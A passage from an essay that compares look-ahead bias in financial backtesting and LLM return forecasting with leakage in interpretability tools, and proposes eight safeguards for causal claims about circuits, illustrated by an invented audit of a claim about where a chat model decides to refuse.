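This works only if the estimated chances are right and some losers survive, because if all 50 had closed, there would be nothing to weight.

The correction made little difference to ter Horst and colleagues' own results for US mutual funds, but it matters more for hedge funds, whose returns vary more. In a later version of their study, Baquero and colleagues (2005) found a bias of up to 3.8% over four quarters, with the size depending on how the funds had ranked. Hedge funds also choose whether to report their returns. Ter Horst and Verbeek (2007) estimate in *Fund Liquidation, Self-selection, and Look-ahead Bias in the Hedge Fund Industry* that closures and selective reporting together can inflate expected returns by as much as 8% a year.

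### Parameters fitted to the whole period

Under a popular trading rule, an investor holds a share whenever its average price over the last $m$ days is above its average over the last $n$ days, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. The rule uses only past prices, but if an analyst chooses $m$ and $n$ by trying every combination on the data from 2000 to 2020, whether the investor holds the share in 2005 depends on prices from 2015. This dependence corresponds to fitting-time leakage in the tuned lens.

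*Walk-forward testing* avoids this by testing a rule only on years after the data used to fit it, as an investor could have done at the time. The analyst fits the rule on data from 2000 to 2004 and tests it on 2005, then refits it with 2005 included and tests it on 2006, and so on.

This leaves little data for fitting in the early years, so some analysts instead use the data on both sides of a test period. They then have to remove observations near its edges. Suppose a model predicts the return over the next 20 days and the test period is days 101 to 150. The outcomes run from day 102 to day 170. *Purging* removes from the fitting data every day whose 20-day outcome overlaps with that range, here days 82 to 100 and 151 to 169. An *embargo* removes some further days after the test period, because prices and averages on those days still reflect what happened during it. Because the model has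 still learned from data later than the test period, this design estimates how well a method works in general but doesn't simulate what an investor could have earned at the time.

### The best of many attempts

An analyst who respects every date can still be misled by trying many rules and reporting the best one. The usual measure of a rule's performance is its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of those returns, converted to a yearly figure. With one year of data, the measured Sharpe ratio of a rule with no skill is approximately a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use an approximation for the expected maximum of $N$ such draws:

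$$E[\max_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\, Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right],$$

where $Z^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\gamma \approx 0.577$. For ten rules this gives 1.57, although none of them has any skill.

More data helps because the spread of the measured ratios is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, an analyst who tries 45 independent rules can expect the best one to have a measured ratio of 1 by luck. By the same calculation, an analyst who tries 1,000 rules would need about 10.6 years of data to keep the expected best ratio at 1.

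Keeping some data aside for a final test doesn't solve this if the analyst can go back and try again. Bailey and colleagues point out that this method doesn't account for the number of attempts. They praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and announced they would publish its results six months later, using data that didn't exist yet.

Another approach is to raise the standard as the number of attempts grows. The deflated Sharpe ratio (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) compares a rule with the best result that luck would produce over all the attempts, and also adjusts for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. A single rule with no predictive power has about a 2% chance of a one-year Sharpe ratio of 2 or more, while the best of ten independent ones has about a 21% chance. The correction requires counting every attempt, including those the analyst abandoned.

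A second measure estimates the *probability of backtest overfitting*. Analysts cut the data into blocks, pick the best rule on half of the blocks, and check its rank on the other half. They repeat this for every way of dividing the blocks in half and record how often the chosen rule ranks below the median. The teaching text *Backtesting and Validation* recommends rejecting a strategy if this happens in more than 5% of cases.

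Choosing how to group the data can bias a test as much as choosing the rule. Lo and MacKinlay (1989) studied tests that sort shares into portfolios by a characteristic, such as company size, that researchers had picked because of patterns in the data. Such a test, designed to reject a true model 5% of the time, can reject it every time, even if the characteristic is only slightly correlated with the errors in the individual shares.

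Linnainmaa and Roberts tested the patterns on older data. They collected company accounts from printed manuals going back to 1918, long before the periods in which most of the patterns had been discovered. Two of the best-known patterns, based on companies' profitability and investment, showed no statistically reliable returns in the data from before 1963. If a pattern disappears after its discovery, traders may have exploited it until it was gone. Older data avoids this problem because traders couldn't have exploited a pattern before anyone had found it.

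### Forecasters that remember the outcome

Analysts now ask language models to forecast returns from old news, but a model's training data may include the outcome. A point-in-time database can't prevent this, because the later information is in the model's parameters.

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's shares had gone up or down on 29 July. They gave it only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, and allowed it to answer "unknown". The model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999.

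They use this kind of question as a measure of memory, which they call *lookahead propensity*:

$$\mathrm{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down}).$$

For news from 2012 to 2023, LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases, and in about 42% the model put nearly all the probability on "unknown". For news from 2024, after the model's training data ended, LAP was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases.

To find out whether the forecasts use this memory, Gao and colleagues had the model rate 91,357 headlines as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's shares. They then estimated

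$$\text{next-day return} = \beta_1 s + \beta_2\, \mathrm{LAP} + \beta_3\,(s \times \mathrm{LAP}) + \text{company and date effects} + \text{error},$$

where $s$ is the rating. A positive $\beta_3$ means that the ratings predict returns better when the model remembers more. An increase of one in the rating went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. They found a weaker effect of the same kind when the model predicted companies' investment spending from earnings calls.

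A forecaster with no memory at all could also show a positive $\beta_3$. Large price moves get more press coverage, so a model is more likely to remember them. A good headline also goes with a larger gain on days with large moves, but the rating has only three values and can't reflect their size. In the 2024 data, $\beta_3$ was no longer significant, but this doesn't settle the matter, because LAP was so close to zero throughout that the test could hardly have found an effect.

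The direction of the model's answer to the memory question, which included no headline, also predicted returns. This is strong evidence that the model remembers outcomes, but not that it uses those memories when it rates a headline. Similarly, finding information in an activation does not show that the network uses it.

### Models with a training cutoff

The most reliable remedy is to train a model only on text from before the period it will forecast. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, one for each yearly data cutoff from 2013 to 2024. The models also needed examples to learn to follow instructions, and a modern model writing those examples could introduce later knowledge. The paper therefore limited the examples to words from a source document of the right year, plus common connecting words. Modern models still chose the source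 documents, so some hindsight may remain in the selection, though probably not much.

They then compared two ways of rating 61,290 headlines. In the fair version, each year's headlines were rated by the model whose training data ended the year before. In the biased version, the 2024 model rated the headlines from every year. A portfolio based on the ratings had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 in the fair version and 3.65 in the biased one. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rating predicted a return 0.283 percentage points higher in the fair version and 0.330 percentage points higher in the biased one.

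Yan and colleagues also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 0.264 percentage points. They get it by predicting returns from the fair rating $s^f$ and the difference between the two ratings, $s^b - s^f$. But

$$\beta_1 s^f + \beta_2 (s^b - s^f) = (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\, s^f + \beta_2 s^b,$$

so $\beta_2$ is just the weight on the second model's rating once we know the first's. Two imperfect readers of the same headline usually do better together than either does alone, so this weight would probably be positive even if neither had seen the future. The gap between 0.283 and 0.330 is a safer measure, although the 2024 model may also be slightly better for other reasons. Comparing two models with the same cutoff but different random starts would show how much of the premium comes from having a second opinion.

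*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) proposes a standard benchmark based on simulated trading. AI agents trade five large US technology stocks in two six-month periods, one covered by the models' training data and one mostly or wholly after it. Buying and holding the shares earned about 25% in each period. The table shows the difference between each strategy's return and that figure, in percentage points.

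| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, a commercial model with a 2020 cutoff | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The ordinary models lost their advantage and the model with an early cutoff kept its smaller one, as we would expect if memory had helped. But random trading, which doesn't use memory, also did 10 points worse. With five stocks and one pair of periods, chance could explain much of the difference. Benhenda describes the work as a proof of concept and recommends testing at least 20 to 30 stocks over four or more periods.

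### Subtracting what a model remembers

Training a large model for every cutoff date is expensive, so some researchers try to remove the memory while the model writes its answer. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust a large model's scores for the next token using two small models. They train one on the material to forget and the other on material to keep:

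$$\text{adjusted} = \text{large model} + \alpha\,(\text{keep} - \text{forget}).$$

If the "forget" model gives a token a much higher probability than the "keep" model does, the method lowers that token's score. This made Gemma 3 27B much less likely to recall the company takeovers it was meant to forget, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. A second experiment reduced the influence of old reports about two airlines on the model's choice of shares. This shows that the method can remove an outdated impression, which is different from removing knowledge of the future. The method also depends on all three models formatting their answers alike.

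Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use a single model twice. One prompt contains the financial data for a decision. The other leaves out the data and encourages the model to recall what happened. They combine the two sets of scores as

$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{score with data} - \alpha\,\text{score from memory},$$

and make $\alpha$ larger on dates when the model is unusually confident about the share's direction.

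The correction reduced the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's investments in five large technology companies from 2010 to 2020 by an average of 45%, and Phi-4's by 19%. In 2025, after both models' training data ended, it didn't change Phi-4's results and raised Qwen's slightly. When eleven models were ranked by their results on a US share index fund, the correction raised the correlation between the 2010–2020 and 2025 rankings from 0.78 to 0.85. Hiding company names lowered the correlation to 0.55, and telling the models more firmly not to use later knowledge lowered it to 0.48.

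A fall in returns doesn't prove that the method removed hindsight and nothing else. Even before the correction, Qwen had earned less than an investor who simply held the shares, for all five companies. And the formula doesn't remove memory exactly. Suppose the score with data is the sum of evidence $e$ and memory $m$, and the second prompt produces a memory score $m'$. The result is

$$(1+\alpha)\,e + (1+\alpha)\,m - \alpha\, m'.$$

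With $\alpha = 1$, memory disappears only if $m'$ is exactly twice $m$. If the two are equal, memory keeps its full strength and only the evidence gains weight. If $m'$ is three times $m$, memory counts against the right answer, so the result still depends on information from the future. Li and colleagues say that their method is only a partial remedy and that nobody can measure exactly how much of a result came from memory.

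### Counterparts in interpretability

Most of these errors have a close match among the ways that later computation enters an explanation.

| Error in finance | Counterpart in interpretability | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Using accounts before publication, or in their corrected form | Reading later layers or tokens to describe an earlier activation | Later accounts bring new facts. Later layers mostly bring computation on facts the network already had. |
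| Fitting a rule's parameters to the whole period | Fitting a lens, a transcoder or a patching direction to later activations or the output | Fitting only on earlier data helps in finance. Every text that a lens learns from has its own later layers. |
| Leaving out funds that closed | Studying only the runs that the model answered correctly | A closed fund's records may be lost. Researchers can keep every wrong run. |
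| Reporting the best of many trading rules | Reporting the best of many latents, layers or directions | New market data takes years to arrive. New prompts are quick to write and run. |
| Forecasting with a model that remembers the outcome | Describing an activation with a labeller or verbaliser that knows the answer | A training cutoff removes the knowledge. A verbaliser needs much of the same knowledge to do its job. |

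The second row matters most for anyone who wants to borrow methods from finance. Testing a trading rule on later years can expose parameters that fit the past too closely. But a tuned lens can easily pass a test on new texts, because the later layers perform the same computation on them as on the texts used to fit the lens. Passing such a test shows that the lens predicts the output well, which was already clear.

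Interpretability researchers have a much bigger advantage in return, because a network's forward pass is deterministic and they can repeat a run exactly, change one activation and measure what follows. Finance researchers can't rerun July 2020 without Kodak's loan to see what happens to the shares, so they have to rely on cutoff dates, weights and corrections for luck.

Live trading can expose look-ahead bias, because a strategy's returns no longer benefit from hindsight once investors put money into it. A strategy that worked only because of the bias usually does worse than it did in backtests. Interpretability has no equivalent check, so if a lens shows "Japan" several layers too early, the mistake can last until someone designs an experiment to look for it.

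## Safeguards for causal claims about circuits

Interpretability has no market to expose its mistakes, so researchers have to look for leakage deliberately. The eight steps in the table for doing this combine published practices, a few borrowed from finance, with tests for problems like the one in the sushi example. Nobody seems to have tried all eight together.

| Step | What researchers do | What would count against the claim | Leakage it can detect |
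|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Name the cut, and say whether the claim is about presence, computation or use | No possible result would contradict it | None directly, but it settles what counts as later |
| 2. Inventory | List what the tool reads, what its builders fitted it to, and how people chose the runs, components and labels | The claim depends on later material that nobody can remove | All four kinds, on paper |
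| 3. Early-only rerun | Produce the explanation again from data before the cut | The explanation disappears or changes | Reading-time, selection and labelling |
| 4. Future swap | Keep everything up to the cut and exchange what follows | The explanation changes | Reading-time |
| 5. Cue baseline | Repeat the analysis with something that has the cue but not the computation | The baseline does as well | Fitting-time and labelling |
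| 6. Planned intervention | Write down predictions, then change the activation at the cut and at the supposed intermediate step | The effects differ from the predictions | Fitting-time |
| 7. Recomputation block | Stop later layers from producing the concept again | The concept's effect disappears | Fitting-time |
| 8. Fresh test | Repeat the tests on new prompts and report every analysis tried | The result shrinks or vanishes | Selection |

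### Stating the claim and what went into it

Almost any result fits a claim such as "layer 12 handles refusal", so experiments can rarely refute it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They still can't say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other mechanisms may produce the same behaviour.

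In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supported. They attributed this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. Verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" sound causal even when an author means something weaker.

The inventory covers a tool's history as well as its inputs. It includes the final predictions that builders fitted a lens to, the excerpts that a labelling model saw when it labelled a latent, and the rule for keeping or discarding prompts when studying a circuit. It also includes how the layer was chosen, which is easy to forget. Someone who checks 40 layers and reports the earliest one with a striking result has used the results to choose the layer.

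### Taking the future away, and swapping it

How to do the early-only rerun depends on the tool. A labelling model can read excerpts that stop at the active token. A causal crosscoder can replace an acausal one, although it needs more latents to perform as well. Setting the later layers to zero in an acausal crosscoder isn't a fair test, because its encoder wasn't trained on such inputs. The tuned lens and the J-lens have no early-only version, because they are designed to stand in for the later layers.

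The future swap is stricter in one way, because it keeps the tool exactly as it is. Let $a$ be the activations up to the cut, $b$ the later ones and $\varphi$ the tool's parameters. Researchers replace $b$ with later activations $b^*$ from another run and check whether

$$T(a, b; \varphi) = T(a, b^*; \varphi),$$

where $T$ is the explanation. They should do this both with the text after the cut and with the layers above it. For a method that uses gradients, they have to put the later layers in the other state and calculate the gradient again. If the method also chooses which latents to show, they should repeat the choice, and the swap will then catch some selection leakage too.

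A crosscoder that uses layer 30 to describe layer 10 will usually fail this test. A tuned lens always passes because it doesn't read $b$, so both sides reduce to $T(a; \varphi)$, whatever $\varphi$ contains. The later layers influenced $\varphi$ when the builders fitted the lens on other texts, and the swap doesn't change $\varphi$. Transcoders and labels written before the run pass for the same reason. Passing is therefore good evidence against reading-time leakage but no evidence against fitting-time leakage, which takes baselines and interventions to detect.

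### Baselines that have the cue

In the sushi example, the baseline was the word's bare embedding. For a claim about planning, it was a reader with only the text so far. Both baselines include the cue that might explain the result but not the computation the researcher claims to have found.

Many researchers use a weaker baseline, a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar artefact in a language model with random weights. When the model was run on 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could still predict their sentiment better than chance, presumably because the activations still depended on the words. The paper recommends comparing every finding with such a null model. If the real network beats all of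 $B$ random versions, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05.

Comparing a trained network with a random one rules out findings that need no training. But a trained network that only detects dangerous topics would easily beat the random one, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had computed a decision to refuse.

Control tasks, which train probes on random labels, have the same weakness. If a probe scores 90% on refusals and 60% on random labels, the 30-point difference, called selectivity, makes it unlikely that the probe merely memorised its examples. But a probe that had picked up on the word "poison" would be just as selective, because the topic is also a real pattern in the data.

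The data used to score explanations may also need baselines. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in such data, including rules based on a token's position in an excerpt. If a scorer can do well with a rule like this, a high score isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

### Interventions with predictions

A useful prediction concerns the intermediate step and specifies how large the effect should be and what should stay the same. For example, if the explanation is that the model identifies Texas and then finds Austin, replacing Texas with California at that step should change the city but not the kind of answer.

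*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, is a good example of how to record predictions. It put every confirmatory metric, threshold and predicted direction under version control before the data existed or before anyone had read them. It marks each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, for example because an intervention didn't work properly, and never counts an unscoreable prediction as a pass. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of dictionary features in Gemma, found the reverse of its registered prediction. Because the researchers had fixed the analysis beforehand, they could not quietly choose another.

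An intervention meant to test a tool's explanation shouldn't use a direction that comes from that tool. In the sushi example, removing the lens direction for "Japan" destroyed the prediction whether the activation represented the country or only the cue. It is safer to use a whole activation from a real run, or the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts chosen without regard to the model's answers.

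Even after a successful intervention, researchers can't tell whether the concept was already at the cut or later layers derived it from something there. They can use the recomputation block to test this. They keep the activation at the cut and replace what a range of later layers adds to it with what those layers added in another run. If the concept was already at the cut, its effect should survive. As in the sushi example, researchers should also try the block on a case where they know the concept is present.

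### Keeping activations realistic

The planned intervention and the recomputation block can both push a network into states that no text would produce, and its behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works. The future swap carries less of this risk because usually only the tool, not the network, receives the unusual combination.

Setting activations to zero or to their average commonly causes problems because it can create values the model never produces. Suppose a feature is +1 when the model refuses and −1 when it answers, and the two happen equally often. Its average is 0, a value it never takes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which proposes a general test for explanations, recommends using activations from other real inputs instead. These keep their usual range and variation but lose their connection to the current prompt. Mueller and colleagues follow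 the same principle in their benchmark.

An intervention can combine activations that are each realistic but wouldn't occur together. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking replacements from prompts of the same length and topic, and by adding directions only at strengths that occur naturally. They can also run a sham intervention, which replaces activations with those from a prompt that should lead to the same answer. If the answer changes, the procedure itself is disrupting the model's computation.

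How closely a simplified model matches the original network can depend heavily on the strength of the intervention used to test it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a small digit-recognition network with simplified versions of it while swapping hidden units between images. One version gave the same answer as the original in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention strengths, since no single one is correct.

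### An audit of a claim about refusal

In an invented example, a researcher applies a tuned lens to 100 requests that a 40-layer chat model refused. At layer 12, the lens's top word is a refusal word such as "Sorry" for 92 of them. The researcher concludes that the refusal is settled by layer 12.

An auditor first sets the cut between earlier and later computation at layer 12 on the last token of the prompt, where the lens was applied. If the decision is settled there, the activation should already distinguish requests the model will refuse from those it will answer, and later layers should carry out the decision instead of making it.

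The inventory shows two kinds of leakage. One came from the lens, which its builders had fitted to the model's final predictions. The other came from the researcher, who had looked only at refused requests, chosen the refusal words after reading the replies, and searched all 40 layers before reporting the twelfth.

For the early-only rerun, the auditor can't remove the later layers from the lens's fitting, but she can remove the selection. Before running the model, she writes 400 requests on dangerous topics and a list of refusal words. The model refuses 200 requests and answers the other 200, including questions such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. At layer 12, the lens shows a refusal word for 184 of the refused requests, the same 92% as before, but also for 150 of the answered ones. When the lens shows a refusal word, the model refuses 55% of the time, compared with 50% overall.

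The lens necessarily passes the future swap on all 400 requests, so the cue baseline is more informative. A probe on layer 12 correctly predicts the model's choice for 70% of new requests, while a classifier that sees only the topic words gets 68%, a difference small enough to be chance. At layer 26, the probe gets 95%.

Next, the auditor writes 100 pairs of requests, matched within each pair for topic and length, where the model refuses one and answers the other. She predicts that copying the last token's activation at layer 12 from the refused request to the answered one will produce a refusal in at least 80% of pairs if the claim is right. It does so in 6%, compared with 4% when the activation comes from another answered request. Copying the activation at layer 26 instead produces a refusal in 82% of pairs.

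She also tests the supposed intermediate step, recognising danger, by adding the average difference between dangerous and ordinary requests at layer 12. Refusals of ordinary requests rise from 1% to 24%, so later layers do use some information about danger from layer 12. Someone who saw only this result could easily have taken it as confirmation of the original claim.

For the recomputation block, she keeps the activation at layer 12 and replaces everything that layers 13 to 26 add at the last token with what they added in another run. The table shows how often the model then refuses.

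| Run that supplies what layers 13 to 26 add | Requests the model had refused | Requests the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| One that ended in a refusal | 96% | 90% |
| One that ended in an answer | 10% | 4% |

The outcome depends almost entirely on which run supplied the later layers. If the model had settled by layer 12, the columns would differ and the rows would be similar. The 96% and 4% come from sham interventions, since the two runs agree there and the replacement changes little. When she instead replaces the contributions of layers 27 to 40 with those from runs that ended in an answer, 91% of the refusals survive, so replacing the contributions of 14 layers is not enough in itself to undo a decision.

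On 100 new pairs in another language, the exchange produces refusals in 5% of cases at layer 12 and 79% at layer 26. The auditor publishes these figures and the number of layers the first researcher searched.

She can now defend a narrower claim. By layer 12, the last token carries information about whether the topic is dangerous, and later layers use it, but the choice between refusing and answering depends on what layers 13 to 26 add at that token. The choice could still form earlier at another token, such as the last word of the request, and reach the last token through attention in those layers. To test this, she would have to repeat the exchange at those earlier tokens.

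### How many tests, and how many attempts

Searching 40 layers also affects how much data the fresh test needs. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number of tests that will estimate its average to within $\varepsilon$, with error probability $\delta$. If researchers report the best of $K$ candidates, Asiaee's simplest correction divides $\delta$ by $K$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

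With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a layer chosen in advance requires 738 tests, and the best of 40 layers requires only twice as many, 1,476. The formula assumes that researchers also fix the number of tests in advance. If they instead check the results along the way and stop when the results look good, they need intervals that stay valid under repeated checking. Asiaee provides these too, including a version that cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in experiments on high-scoring explanations.

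These intervals account for chance but do not address leakage. As Asiaee points out, a precise estimate of a metric does not guarantee that the metric captures the mechanism.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is the closest published method to the planned intervention. Researchers write their explanation as a simple diagram and match each node to part of the network. The diagram determines which activations should be replaceable without harming performance. If a node stands for "the request is dangerous", its activation should be interchangeable with one from any other dangerous request. Activations in parts of the network that the diagram leaves out should be interchangeable with those from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements at once, and researchers measure how much of the network's performance remains.

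Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The model kept 72% of its performance when the team tested three claims about its attention heads together, and 84% or 88% when the team tested them in pairs. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, which makes the test harder to pass. The team also tested explanations of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. The usual simple account preserved only 35% of performance on text where such heads are likely to help. The figure rose to 86% after the team added more routes for information to the account.

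The method doesn't depend on where an explanation came from, so it can test one that a leaky tool suggested. It could also expose a circuit that skips a step, because the explanation would treat the skipped part as unimportant and replacing that part would do damage. But it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every dangerous request in the dataset led to a refusal, "dangerous" and "will refuse" would permit the same replacements. In the audit, the dangerous requests that the model answered made it possible to distinguish the two.

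Few researchers have adopted the method for large models. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that it is moderately annoying to implement and that it makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. He considers the negative results its main contribution, and they helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research. Another commenter pointed to several successful uses on very small models.

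### Benchmarks and how reliable circuits have proved

Most other standards measure faithfulness as the share of a model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces, and the best methods now do very well on this measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, including a private test set. In the task of choosing between two names, attribution patching with integrated gradients found circuits whose average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.01 to 0.04 in four language models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random circuits.

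The benchmark also includes a model that was trained to contain a known circuit, so its true connections are known. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a true connection above a false one. The methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81, and random ranking scored 0.44. The integrated-gradients method that came so close to the models' behaviour scored 0.71. A simpler version that uses average activations matched the behaviour of all four language models less closely but scored 0.78. One small model isn't enough to establish a general pattern, but the result is a reason not to treat similar behaviour as proof that a method has found the right mechanism. Participation was also low, with three teams in this part of the competition and one in the other.

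In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) explain why matching a network's behaviour may not be enough to identify a circuit. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests for the same network.

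Published circuits may also include unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether six of them preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they are minimal. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

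A circuit can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) traced circuits for six tasks in five models and then removed them. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks and found with integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks shared 56%.

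For most tasks, these circuits still mattered more than random sets of the same size and composition. With only that control, they would have looked like task-specific mechanisms. Circuits of individual neurons were much more task-specific, but they varied widely between examples. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

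Changing the prompts can matter as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. A score of 0.07 is already poor, so this circuit would have failed even without the test on sentences about three people.

A more encouraging example is *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between the models' judgements on original and corrupted inputs. When the researchers retraced the circuits with reworded instructions, the new circuits overlapped the old ones about as much as circuits from two halves of the same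 data overlapped each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap. The researchers also retraced two models' circuits with a second method, a sensible precaution given how much Li and Subramani's methods disagreed.

A circuit that met all these standards would be much more credible, but none of them is designed to detect leakage. Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five qualities: accurate attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. An explanation could do well on all five and still place a step several layers too early, as long as the components it names matter. The cue baseline and the recomputation block address that error more directly.

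### Exploration needs leaky tools

Researchers could object that these safeguards would stifle discovery, because researchers often don't know what to look for until they have seen the answer. An acausal crosscoder quickly shows which concepts occur in a run, and a lens fitted to later layers can suggest where an unstated idea first appears. If researchers had to complete eight steps before mentioning any such observation, they would make far fewer of them.

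This is a good argument for using leaky tools, but not for relying on them alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues allow that evidence with no guarantee of generalising might be enough for exploration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in a neighbouring field, allowing researchers to explore as long as they label the work as exploration. Horton and colleagues doubt that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but the paper argues that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because nothing else discourages people from trying analyses until one works. Much the same applies to interpretability, where it is easy to run a lens on another layer.

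New prompts alone can't confirm a hypothesis from a tuned lens, because the same error recurs when the lens is applied to them. Confirming it requires a different kind of evidence, such as the effect of swapping whole activations. In the audit, it was reasonable to find layer 12 with the lens but a mistake to use the same lens as proof.

Shlegeris takes a more radical position. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of large models, and would judge tools by how well they perform practical tasks, such as detecting tampered measurements. Someone who only needs an alarm that goes off before a harmful reply can ignore most of the eight steps, as long as the alarm uses only information available before the reply begins. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on one task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on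 that task but fail elsewhere. For example, an alarm that responds to dangerous topics would work well until the model received a dangerous request on an ordinary-looking topic.
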